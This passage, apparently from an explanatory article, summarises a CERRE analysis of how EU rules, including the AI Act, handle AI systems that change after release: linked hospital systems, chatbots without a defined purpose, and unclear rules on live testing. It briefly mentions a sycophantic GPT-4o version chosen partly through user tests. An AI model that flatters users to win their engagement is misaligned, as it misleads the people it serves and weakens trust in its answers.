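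Assessing each device separately can also miss the links between them. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those estimates to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update allowed by an approved plan makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system may now receive estimates outside the range its maker tested, so it could perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

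### What the rules leave out for chatbots

A general chatbot falls outside both sets of rules unless its maker or another company gives it a medical or high-risk purpose. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment for a defined purpose, so regulators have no baseline for judging how much they have changed. A company that builds a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company's status is less clear if its staff only ask a chatbot to summarise CVs and then rank the applicants themselves.

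Other parts of the AI Act do apply to chatbots, including a ban on certain manipulative practices, required summaries of training data and, for the most capable models, a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. These may cover some harmful results of learning from users, but they don't require a developer to declare in advance how far users' reactions may change a model.

The law is also unclear on live tests like the one that helped select HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It provides a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. CERRE warns that a strict reading would burden developers who routinely try new versions on users, and that a lenient one would weaken the Act. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which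 have a commercial interest in the answer, were among the companies that gave support or input to the series. Under either reading, these provisions determine when a developer's obligations begin but don't address whether it may choose a model by how many users return.
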